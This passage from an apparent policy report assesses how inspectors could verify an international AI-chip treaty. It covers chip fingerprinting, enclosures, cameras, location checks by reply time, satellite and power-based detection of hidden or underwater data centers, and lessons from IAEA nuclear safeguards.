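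Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They used eight runs from each set of ten as the chip's registered record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match of two runs. Because they tested so few chips, the true rate for paired runs could be as low as 98.5%. At that rate, up to 70 genuine chips would fail to match their own records in a round of 4,650 examinations, although inspectors could repeat the test on those.

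Another way to recognise a chip is to measure how long its processing units take to reach different parts of its memory. Alpay and Alpay (2026) measured this on five rented chips in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*. On one of them, the pattern of delays hardly changed during six hours at full load. The method also told a V100, an H200 and a B200 apart, so it could expose an old chip passed off as a newer one. It separated two individual chips perfectly, but they were different models, which makes the task easier. Tee and Happel's test is better evidence that inspectors could distinguish thousands of chips of the same model.

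Nobody in either study tried to forge a fingerprint. Tee and Happel say researchers still need to find out whether an opponent could simulate a chip, and whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use. If fingerprints drift with age, a treaty that relied on them would produce more false alarms every year.

### Enclosures and altered circuits

A chip that passes an identity check may still have been altered. Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service from Nvidia, partly addresses this problem. According to Nvidia, it compares signed measurements from a chip with reference values and reports whether the chip has passed. Customers can run the check daily or on demand. It should catch altered firmware, the software built into the chip, but somebody who changed the circuits might leave both the firmware and the identification key intact. Nvidia also runs the service,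 and China would be unlikely to trust an American company's report on American chips.

An enclosure with sensors that detect attempts to open it would protect a chip or server better than a seal. In one design that Scher and Thiergart describe, the enclosure destroys the chip when it detects tampering. The state would then lose a chip with each failed attempt, whereas it loses almost nothing when a seal is damaged.

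False alarms would be expensive if enclosures destroyed chips automatically. If 0.1% of enclosures gave a false alarm each year, owners of 20.2 million chips at about $31,000 each would lose about 20,000 chips a year, worth about $630 million. They would probably prefer an enclosure that only recorded the opening, but that record would also have to survive the attack. Baker and colleagues list designing and manufacturing suitable enclosures among the problems researchers still have to solve.

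Inspectors could look for altered circuits directly by imaging the layers of a finished chip and comparing them with the design. Engineers write the design in a hardware description language, which is code that specifies what the circuits do. Software then turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors and wires. Baker and colleagues consider it an open research problem to check whether a scanned layout matches the code.

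Even a perfect match between chips and their design would not rule out a hidden function if the state that owns the chips also designs them. The state could include the function in the design it gives to inspectors, and every chip would then match. Inspectors would have to understand the design as well as compare the chips with it. Baker and colleagues therefore call for the security parts of future chips to follow open designs that many experts have examined.

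Imaging also usually destroys the chip, so inspectors could image only a few. Dissecting 45 chips drawn at random would give a 90% chance of finding an altered one only if about 5% of the stock, or about a million of today's chips, had been altered. Inspectors would almost certainly miss a violation involving 10,000 chips. Dissection is therefore more useful for checking new models and production batches, in which one change affects every chip, than for finding a few thousand chips altered later.

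### What cameras add between visits

Inspectors see a building only on the day they visit. If a state took 10,000 H100s from a data center for a two-day training run and returned them before the next visit, a working camera at the door would record 1,250 heavy servers, each holding eight chips, leaving and coming back.

Cameras that take still pictures at intervals can miss the removal of a few servers. Suppose a camera takes one picture every ten minutes and carrying a server past it takes three minutes. Each server then has a 30% chance of appearing in a picture. If a state moved eight servers at unrelated times, the chance of at least one appearing would be 94%. With two servers, which could hold 16 chips, it would be only 51%. A state that learned the schedule could avoid every picture. Continuous video closes these gaps but produces far more footage to review.

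Cameras also fail. One that works 99% of the time records nothing for 88 hours a year, which is longer than the two-day training run. A state could hardly plan around random failures, but it controls the building's power and can choose when to cut it. It can also remove the cameras, as Iran did with some of the IAEA's in 2022. A recount after the power returned would find nothing missing if the chips were already back, so inspectors would have to arrive during the outage to catch their absence. Seals on the cabinets could also show that somebody had opened them during the outage, unless the state had learned to defeat the seals.

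Avellar and Grunewald describe several protections for cameras. The IAEA puts its surveillance cameras in containers that reveal tampering. Inspectors can place each camera within view of another, so that anyone who approaches one appears on the other's recording. A laser scanner can also detect movement around the same equipment, so a cheat would have to fool a second kind of sensor. IAEA-grade cameras aren't on general sale, so inspectors under a chip treaty would have to order them specially or make do with commercial models.

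A state might replace the live feed with synthetic video. Software can already generate convincing video in real time, and Avellar and Grunewald consider this a significant threat. They recommend cameras that sign their footage with a secret key, so that inspectors can reject footage from any other source. During a live session, inspectors can also ask people on site to do something unpredictable, such as open a particular server or hold up a code. Nobody can respond to such requests when a fixed camera monitors an empty room, so continuous monitoring depends more on the camera's key.

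A signature shows which camera took a picture, but the scene in front of the lens may be staged. In the smuggling case where the accused allegedly filled racks with dummy servers, a genuine camera would have shown a full data center. Video is therefore much better at showing that something moved than at showing what is inside a metal box. Inspectors could test the chips in person, then use cameras to check that nobody replaces them afterward.

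### How reply time limits distance

A chip can help to prove its own location because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable message, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the time. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so the chip can be no farther away than

d = ½ × v × t

where v is the speed of the signal and t is the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. It can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, because a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds.

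The limit should allow for the fastest link that a state could build. Radio signals travel through air at almost the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit in this example to 600 km and still excludes Hainan. The calculation gives a maximum distance. The true distance is usually much shorter, because signing by the chip and delays in network equipment add to the measured time.

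Replies to several servers narrow the area where the chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. Some systems also estimate the actual distance from typical internet speeds. This is riskier because a state with an unusually direct cable can make a chip appear closer than it is. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance as a technical problem. For a treaty, the maximum possible distance is safer to use because physics guarantees it, provided that the reply really comes from the chip.

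A state that had copied the chip's key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer location checks for a chip it had moved to Hainan. Tee and Happel propose using their fingerprint instead of the key, but it takes about 2.9 seconds to compute. If a state found a way to run the fingerprint program 1% faster, it would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel to a chip 2,900 km away and back. The test would have to become far quicker, or its running time far more predictable, before anyone could infer much about a chip's location from the reply time.

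### What the location trials measured

In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several ways of locating AI chips and judged timing a chip's reply to a message the most promising. Developers have since demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, though Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Such a demonstration shows that a chip can sign and return the message, but not how often the method would expose a moved chip.

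Alpay and Alpay published measured distances. They first timed signals between 30 reference points and a rented machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. From the closest reference point, they could establish only that the machine was within 3,168 km. The results ruled out New York, Mumbai and seven other distant cities, but not Reykjavik.

They did much better with more reference points closer to the machine. They located a computer with a B200 chip to within 44 km of its claimed data center, using 168 volunteer-run internet probes around the world. They discarded one other probe because its reply time was physically impossible for its registered position. A computer with an older V100 was farther from the nearest probe, and they could place it only within 270 km of its claimed site. In both cases, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations they tried.

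The results from the 11 locations show how well one set of measurements separates distant places when the machines' owners don't interfere, but not whether it would catch an owner who cheats. The probes timed replies from the computer that held the chip, while the chip's fingerprint came from a separate measurement. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint prevents another device from answering for the chip, but a state might still have a nearby computer answer the timed signals while the real chip supplied its fingerprint from somewhere else.

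Another trial, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), located ordinary internet computers to within 100 km across much of the area it covered. Accuracy of 44 to 270 km is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is encouraging for export controls. A treaty requires greater accuracy, because even a circle with a radius of 44 km covers about 6,000 square kilometres. That area could contain both a declared data center and a secret one, so a state that moved its chips to a secret site in the same city would pass the check.

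Inspectors could get a much tighter limit on the chip's distance by putting a trusted server inside the data center, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also considers. A reply within 10 millionths of a second would mean the chip is less than 1 km away by cable. But if signing the message takes an extra 100 millionths of a second, the limit grows by 10 km, so the chip would need to respond very quickly. The server would also be in a building the state controls, and anyone who took over the server could falsify the times.

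The same work suggests that the check could be less intrusive if the chip measured its own distance from the server and reported only that it was in a permitted area. Governments worried about revealing the position of military computers might find this easier to accept, but inspectors would have to trust the chip's design even more.

### Nvidia's tool in 2026

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can also help to locate chips. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as optional software for customers to monitor their chips. According to a Reuters report summarised by TechInformed, it would estimate which country a chip was in, partly from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. It became generally available in May 2026.

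On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, which by then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is less than 1.5% of the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had shipped by October 2025. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable or precise method for checking locations in audits, and that the number of chips covered does not measure how well the tool detects diversion.

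The industry's public and private assessments may also differ. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the location checks in a proposed US law untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the law, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the checks, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed his account.

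Fleet Intelligence relies on a program that customers install on their own servers. This is reasonable for a company that wants to show it is obeying export rules, but a government that wanted to hide chips could leave the program off the servers in its secret building.

### Silent chips and older chips

A fast, properly signed reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that it is far away, because the owner or a busy network can delay the message. If there is no reply, the chip may be in a secret data center with no outside connection, but it may also be broken, switched off, in transit or still in its box.

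Many chips would fail to reply to a location check for legitimate reasons, since Epoch AI estimates that about a fifth of the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running. Inspectors could learn more from a missing reply if they required owners to explain it in advance and to show them any chip that still had not replied by a deadline. They could then use the location check to decide which chips to look for in person. The check would not help them find chips missing from the register, because nobody would send those chips a message.

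Older chips may fail to respond to a check because they don't support it. Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. By October 2025, Nvidia had still shipped more Hoppers than Blackwells. The H100 demonstration suggests that new software could bring many Hoppers into such a system, but chips older than Hopper may lack a suitable key. Fingerprints could help with those chips, since Alpay and Alpay's method worked even on a V100. However, inspectors would first need to record each chip's fingerprint, which they can do only if the owner presents the chip.

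### Which rates come from tests

Only the Los Alamos researchers tried to defeat the devices they were testing, and they found a way past every seal. The trials of fingerprints and location checks used machines whose owners did not resist. Their 98.8% identification rate and 44 km accuracy therefore suggest how often honest owners would pass, which helps inspectors predict false alarms. The trials did not measure the chance of catching a state that extracts keys or forges fingerprints.

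The ratings for the other devices are based on judgement. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video as "medium" and location checks as "high" in effectiveness, but for export controls rather than a treaty between rival states. Baker's 90% for the layer that includes tampering checks is also a judgement. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around both built-in security features and external monitoring devices until research on them has advanced substantially.

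## Finding hidden data centers from a distance

Location checks can't find a chip that nobody has registered, so inspectors have to look for the building it is in. A hall with thousands of AI chips draws a lot of electricity, turns nearly all of it into heat, and needs equipment to remove the heat. Satellites can often photograph that equipment, which lets one country search another without asking permission.

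### What shows from outside

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what a trained analyst looks for. The main hall is usually the largest building on the site and has a flat, pale roof. Cooling towers have round fans several feet across, arranged in blocks. Backup generators look like long, thin boxes in rows beside the hall. The substation, where the site takes power from the grid, is often an open lot full of steel frames and transformers. Most of these features are recognisable in commercial satellite images where each pixel covers 50 cm of ground. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

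These signs vary between companies and countries. Some data centers in hot places have indoor substations, and some of Amazon's designs may show no obvious cooling equipment. Ordinary photographs also never show the chips inside.

Construction is easier to see than operation. Workers clear the ground, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and install the cooling. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show where the racks will stand. Satellite companies keep old images, so an analyst who suspects a finished building can look back at its construction. But a state can avoid most of this visible work by putting its chips in an existing building.

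Thermal cameras may help show whether a finished site is running. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published a 3.5-metre resolution image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the image reveals activity inside the data center in near real time. But the Rockdale site mines bitcoin, and heat alone can't distinguish that from training an AI model.

Data centers need many specialised parts besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that public statements and private documents from the suppliers of these parts could point to a hidden site, as could news reports and social media posts.

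### How much power a cluster draws

An H100 needs roughly 1 to 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW). Scher and Thiergart estimate about 6 MW for 5,000, the same as 5,500 American homes. At Scher and Thiergart's rate, 100,000 H100s would draw 120 MW. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate about 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. The chips themselves use only 70 MW of that.

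Newer chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of power for its computing equipment, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW and 100,000 would need 44 MW.

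Whether a satellite can detect a data center depends on the size of its cooling plant, and so on how much power the site draws. If satellites can detect only sites that draw at least 10 MW, a hidden site could hold up to 10,000 H100s today, but about 23,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha's projected efficiency. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, this would cut the power needed to train a given model in a given time by a factor of 4.8 a year. A training run that needed a 10 MW site would need 2.1 MW after one year and 0.4 MW after two.

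### A satellite classifier and its false alarms

In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that judges from a satellite image whether a building is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test can't show where in that range the classifier starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how many larger data centers were in the sample, and a score of 100% means little without that number. If there were ten, we could be 95% confident only that the true detection rate was above 74%, compared with 97% if there were 100.

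Cooling towers are a physical reason to expect a change near 10 MW. They are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller sites generally use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hall for 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of those at or below that size. A cluster of towers beside a small hall is therefore unusual. But 3% of a million small buildings is 30,000, and the classifier would have to tell their towers from those of a data center.

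For a search of a whole country, the false-positive rate (the share of other buildings that the classifier mistakes for data centers) matters more than the 100%. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report that rate. The table shows what different rates would mean in a state with a million buildings, ten of them hidden data centers, if the classifier recognised all ten.

| False-positive rate | Ordinary buildings flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are hidden data centers |
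|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 2 |

If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, inspectors would have to visit 10,000 of them, which is more than three times as many inspections as the IAEA makes in a year. A small test can't rule out an error rate this high. If the classifier made no mistakes on 100 ordinary buildings, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3%, which would mean 30,000 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.001%, researchers would have to test it on about 300,000 ordinary buildings without a single mistake.

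Many of the flagged buildings would be real data centers that had broken no rule. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI accounts for less than a fifth of the power data centers use. A bank would not have to declare a data center without AI chips under a treaty on AI chips, but the building has the same kinds of generators and cooling equipment as an AI data center. A treaty could make the search easier by requiring states to list every large data center, including those without AI chips. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist this, because some of the buildings run classified networks.

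The Federation of American Scientists considers automated detection "primarily conceptual at present". It would need a large set of training images and an accurate model, and data centers are hard to tell apart from other industrial sites. Clymer's classifier is evidence that a program can recognise large data centers, but searching a whole country would be a much harder test.

### Watching known sites and finding unknown ones

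The same study shows how much analysts can learn once they know where to look. Khazna, a data center company, announced in October 2024 that it had started building a 100 MW site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before confirmed that work had begun. In April 2025, the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the frame was still going up in August. (The company may have meant something else by "steel structures".)

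The same site would have been hard to find without the announcement. In May 2024, five months earlier, images showed only some storage units and two fenced construction yards. An analyst would have had little reason to suspect a data center rather than a factory or a warehouse.

Analysts estimated the power capacity of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis from its cooling equipment. Their range of 200 to 500 MW contained the published figure of 300 MW. An estimate this imprecise can show that a declared 20 MW site is really a 300 MW one, but not that a state has added 10,000 H100s to a declared site, since these would increase its power use by only about 10 MW.

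Counting objects outdoors works better. By April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, although the Federation of American Scientists says the company had permission for 15 at the time. But residents already knew about the site and could send an aeroplane over it. Inspectors would need a hostile state's consent to do the same there.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding data centers whose locations are unknown. It studied hyperscale sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and doubts that analysts could reliably find even those, because the buildings may look too generic.

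Epoch AI's survey of large data centers works in a similar way. Researchers often first learn of a site from news, rumours or an existing database. They then study it with satellite images, building permits and company statements, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that many data centers below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity.

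Epoch AI's survey has so far located only about 15% of the world's AI chips. A search for hidden chips might do better, because Epoch AI concentrates on large, visible sites and has never tried to find everything. But the figure shows that a careful public search can fail to locate most chips, even when few owners are trying to hide them.

The largest sites are becoming easier to spot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that xAI's Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 100,000 at the leading sites in mid-2024. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A hidden cluster at the low end of Baker's range would be 140 times smaller than Colossus 2, so public analysts' success in finding the largest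 sites is little evidence that they could find it.

### Where detection breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a cluster can be before each detection method stops working. The table combines their power and cooling figures with the buildings that might be mistaken for a data center of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
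| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Other large data centers, bitcoin mines, heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

Electricity records can also help find data centers, which draw roughly the same power day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 American sites that mine cryptocurrency, some drawing as much as 500 MW. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. A steady 10 MW load is therefore a reason to look more closely at a building, but it doesn't show that the building contains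 an AI cluster.

Utilities would have to provide these records, and in many countries the state hiding the data center could tell them not to. It could also supply the site from its own generators. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly arrange even hundreds of megawatts of power, though not easily. They point out that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

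Other methods have narrower uses:

- Aircraft and drones can take pictures with centimetre-scale detail and from an angle, but they need access to the airspace and still see only the outside of a building.
- Signals intelligence, which includes monitoring network traffic, can't easily recognise a training run from outside. Most of the traffic passes between chips within the site, and an operator can cut its network off from the internet.
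- Sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, noise, or electromagnetic emissions. They have to be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion rather than searching a country.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They warn that this figure rests on one piece of open research, Clymer's classifier. One study can show that detection is possible at that scale, but someone with better images or more time might find smaller sites. False alarms are also an open question, because a classifier can recognise data centers very well and still flag too many other buildings.

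If the state tries to hide its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could confidently rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. These sizes cover all of Baker's range for a serious violation, but they call this part of their analysis under-investigated. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would need far more sensitive methods, since it requires monitoring any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Even 64 H100s, enough to break its cap on training runs within a year, draw less than 0.1 MW and would look like an ordinary air-conditioned office.

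A state could also divide a large cluster among many sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 sites, with 5,000 at each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, below the level at which Clymer's classifier has succeeded. They suggest that a state breaking a treaty could well afford this even if it made the training run 30% more expensive. But more sites would give inspectors more chances to find one. If each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The extra sites help inspectors only if the chance for each site is well above zero. At 1% per site, the chance of finding at least one would be 18%.

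### Underground and disguised sites

A cluster still draws power and gives off heat when a state hides the building. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely choices than underwater ones, because technicians can reach the equipment easily and the construction attracts less attention.

An excavation for a data center can look like mining or civil engineering, so a satellite image may show the digging without revealing its purpose. Once the site is running, it must still release heat. Vibration sensors could also detect machinery underground, where cameras can't see, but inspectors would need permission to place them nearby, and the operator could dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten give no detection rate for vibration sensing.

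A data center disguised as a factory or warehouse requires even less unusual construction, and its deliveries and staff would look normal. Analysts would have to notice that the building did not fit its supposed purpose. A furniture warehouse doesn't need 10 MW of cooling, but a cold store might need a lot, and a chemical plant certainly could. In those cases, the best clue might be a contradiction between the image and other records, such as a factory that uses a lot of electricity but buys few raw materials. Teague and colleagues think completed land sites may be easier to detect than completed underwater ones, but that the difficulty of hiding underwater construction probably outweighs this advantage for inspectors.

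### Underwater sites

Underwater data centers already exist, but they are small. Microsoft ran one off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, with 864 servers drawing 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. A cluster with 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW, which Teague and colleagues say would take 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. They think a well-resourced state could build this if it cared much more about secrecy than about cost.

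They first consider whether a satellite could see the heat. The temperature rise in the surrounding water is approximately

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × h)

where P is the heat output, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the cluster and h is the depth of water through which the heat mixes. In a calm lake, they assume that 150 MW mixes through 35 metres of water moving at 5 millimetres a second past a cluster 300 metres wide. This gives a rise of about 0.7 °C. In summer, when the heat may mix through only the top 10 metres, the rise would be about 2.4 °C.

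In relatively stable seas, surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so a satellite might detect the cluster in the lake. Currents in open coastal water are usually much faster and spread the heat until it can't be distinguished from natural variation. Clouds also block thermal satellites, and conventional ones such as Landsat 8 have pixels 100 metres wide. Teague and colleagues therefore expect thermal detection to fail except in shallow or calm water.

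Sound is slightly more promising. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and an underwater microphone might detect a large cluster from 5 to 20 km away. The microphone would usually have to be inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and oil platforms produce similar sounds, so analysts would need to show that the source was stationary and that the state had declared nothing at that location. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could then confirm what was there. If the treaty allowed such surveys, a state that refused one would attract suspicion.

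The best time to detect the pods is during construction. They are pressure vessels like submarine hulls, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables that a large cluster needs. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find those that stop broadcasting, even through cloud or at night. Analysts could therefore watch a small fleet and a few dozen shipyards instead of an entire coastline. They would miss a cable that a state laid before monitoring began, or one that looked like part of an ordinary wind farm.

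Repairs could also reveal a site at sea, because ships would have to keep returning to it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Software can deal with some failures, but others require technicians to replace or clean parts by hand. Microsoft's underwater servers failed only about an eighth as often as those on land, but they contained no graphics chips and did not run a large training job. A state could avoid repeated visits by installing many spare parts in advance, but this would make the project much slower and more expensive.

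All of this comes from rough calculations and experience with much smaller sites. Nobody appears to have tested whether monitors could find a large underwater cluster. The estimate of its loudness alone could be off by 15 decibels either way, which is a factor of about 30 in power.

### From a signal to a visit

Images and power records can give inspectors reason to suspect a building, but only a visit can show what is inside. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that six included challenge inspections, among them the draft by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors can't make thousands of these visits, so they have to shorten the list of suspected buildings first.

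In the example of a million buildings and ten hidden data centers, suppose the satellite search flags all ten hidden sites and 0.1% of the ordinary buildings, or about 1,000. Analysts then check suppliers' records for unexplained purchases of cooling and electrical equipment. If they find such purchases for half of the hidden sites and 1% of the flagged ordinary buildings, 15 buildings remain on the list, and five of them are data centers. Inspectors could manage 15 visits, and one in three would expose a violation. Requiring both kinds of evidence reduces false alarms, but it also misses more violations, in this case five of the ten hidden data centers.

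The calculation assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent among ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten say that images and electricity records are independent too, but a building with a lot of cooling equipment also tends to use a lot of power. A cold store could look suspicious in both simply because it needs a lot of cooling. Inspectors would do better to combine evidence with different causes, such as an unusual cooling plant and a report from an employee.

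Before asking for a visit, inspectors could compare old satellite images, check building permits and ask the government what the building is for. A good explanation might make the visit unnecessary. But asking also warns the government that the building is under suspicion, so inspectors with strong evidence might request access immediately and keep watching the building until they arrived. To empty a hall with 10,000 H100s, the government would have to remove 1,250 heavy servers. Satellites pass over only at intervals and could miss the trucks carrying them away. The cooling and power equipment would be harder to remove, and the government would have to explain why an empty building needed it.

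If inspectors arrived and found a cold-storage warehouse, other governments might be less willing to support the next inspection request. The number of such mistakes a treaty could survive depends on politics and can't be determined by testing a classifier.

Public research can't show how well intelligence agencies could find hidden data centers because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, agencies may have abilities that don't appear in open studies. An agency might have sharper images, intercepted messages, access to a supplier's computers, or a source inside the project, and intelligence tips have led nuclear inspectors to secret sites before. The published results therefore suggest a minimum for what a powerful state could find. Uncertainty about how much more it would find could deter a government from cheating. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it found a building, and other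 treaty members would then have to decide whether to trust its accusation without that evidence.

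## What nuclear verification caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have worked with secret intelligence tips for decades, and their experience is the longest test of the methods that Baker would adapt to chips. He cites this record as one reason to consider his system highly reliable, because analogous methods "have worked very well historically". Baker's evidence supports this for nuclear material at sites that states have declared, but the older inspection system failed repeatedly at secret sites.

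The inspections come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them and has accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each state declares its uranium and plutonium and the facilities that hold them, and inspectors check the declaration. The IAEA compares the state's reports with its own measurements and with outside information, such as news reports and facts that other governments volunteer (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

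### How the IAEA sets its detection goals

The IAEA's goals specify an amount of material, a deadline and a probability. The amount, called a significant quantity, is roughly what a state would need for one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that bombs need and enrichment concentrates.

The deadline ranges from one month to a year, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium it is one month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (November 2025). The IAEA uses these deadlines to plan how often and how thoroughly to inspect. Its goal for the most sensitive material is the 90–95% chance of detection mentioned earlier. The agency relaxes its goals in countries where it is confident that no secret facilities exist.

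Critics think the amounts are too large, because a bomb might need only an eighth to half as much. They also think the deadlines are out of date, since modern centrifuges enrich uranium faster.

A chip treaty could set its goals in the same way, starting from the number of chips in a dangerous cluster and the time it would take to train a model. The deadlines would be much harder to meet, because 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit in just over two days, and a monthly inspection could come four weeks too late. The number of chips would also need frequent revision as algorithms improved, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did in 1968.

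### The record at declared sites

Baker read many sources and found no mention of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Such safeguards have existed for about 50 years, and dozens of countries have nuclear facilities. Yugoslavia and South Korea reportedly diverted tiny amounts, far below what the IAEA tries to detect.

We can't use this record to calculate a detection rate, meaning the share of attempts that inspectors caught, because no state is known to have made a serious attempt. Perhaps the inspections deterred them all, or perhaps states that wanted a bomb found it easier to build secret facilities.

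Iraq came close to testing whether inspectors would catch a diversion. After it invaded Kuwait in 1990, its government planned to use uranium from a reactor under safeguards in a weapon, despite the prospect of inspections. It dropped the plan only because bombing by the American-led coalition happened to destroy other equipment it needed.

In 1992, the first inspections in North Korea showed that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. This is the closest precedent for catching a state that leaves chips out of its first declaration, but the inspectors could use radioactive residues, which preserve evidence of past work. A data center holds no comparable trace of chips that have been removed.

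### Secret sites in four countries

Baker cites a count of seven countries that sought nuclear weapons while in the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The table covers the four where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities.

| State | What it hid | How long it stayed hidden | What exposed it | What inspectors could do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
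| Iraq | Uranium enrichment | About a decade, until 1991 | Inspections after its defeat in the Gulf War | Search widely, with special powers from the UN Security Council |
| North Korea | Plutonium production and related sites | Up to about three years before the 1992 inspections | Samples from declared sites, then American tips | Request access to the suspected sites, which North Korea refused |
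| Iran | Enrichment and other nuclear work | About 18 years for its centrifuge programme, and two or three for the later Fordow plant | Intelligence tips and public disclosures | Visit, take samples and ask questions, with access that varied over time |
| Syria | A reactor | At least five years, if purchases from 2002 were for it | Intelligence tips, after Israel bombed it in 2007 | Visit the ruins and ask questions, some of which Syria ignored |

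Part of Iraq's secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a site where inspectors regularly visited other buildings. Their job was to check the declared material, and it was all there. An inspector who only checks the serial numbers of registered chips could likewise miss a second cluster next door.

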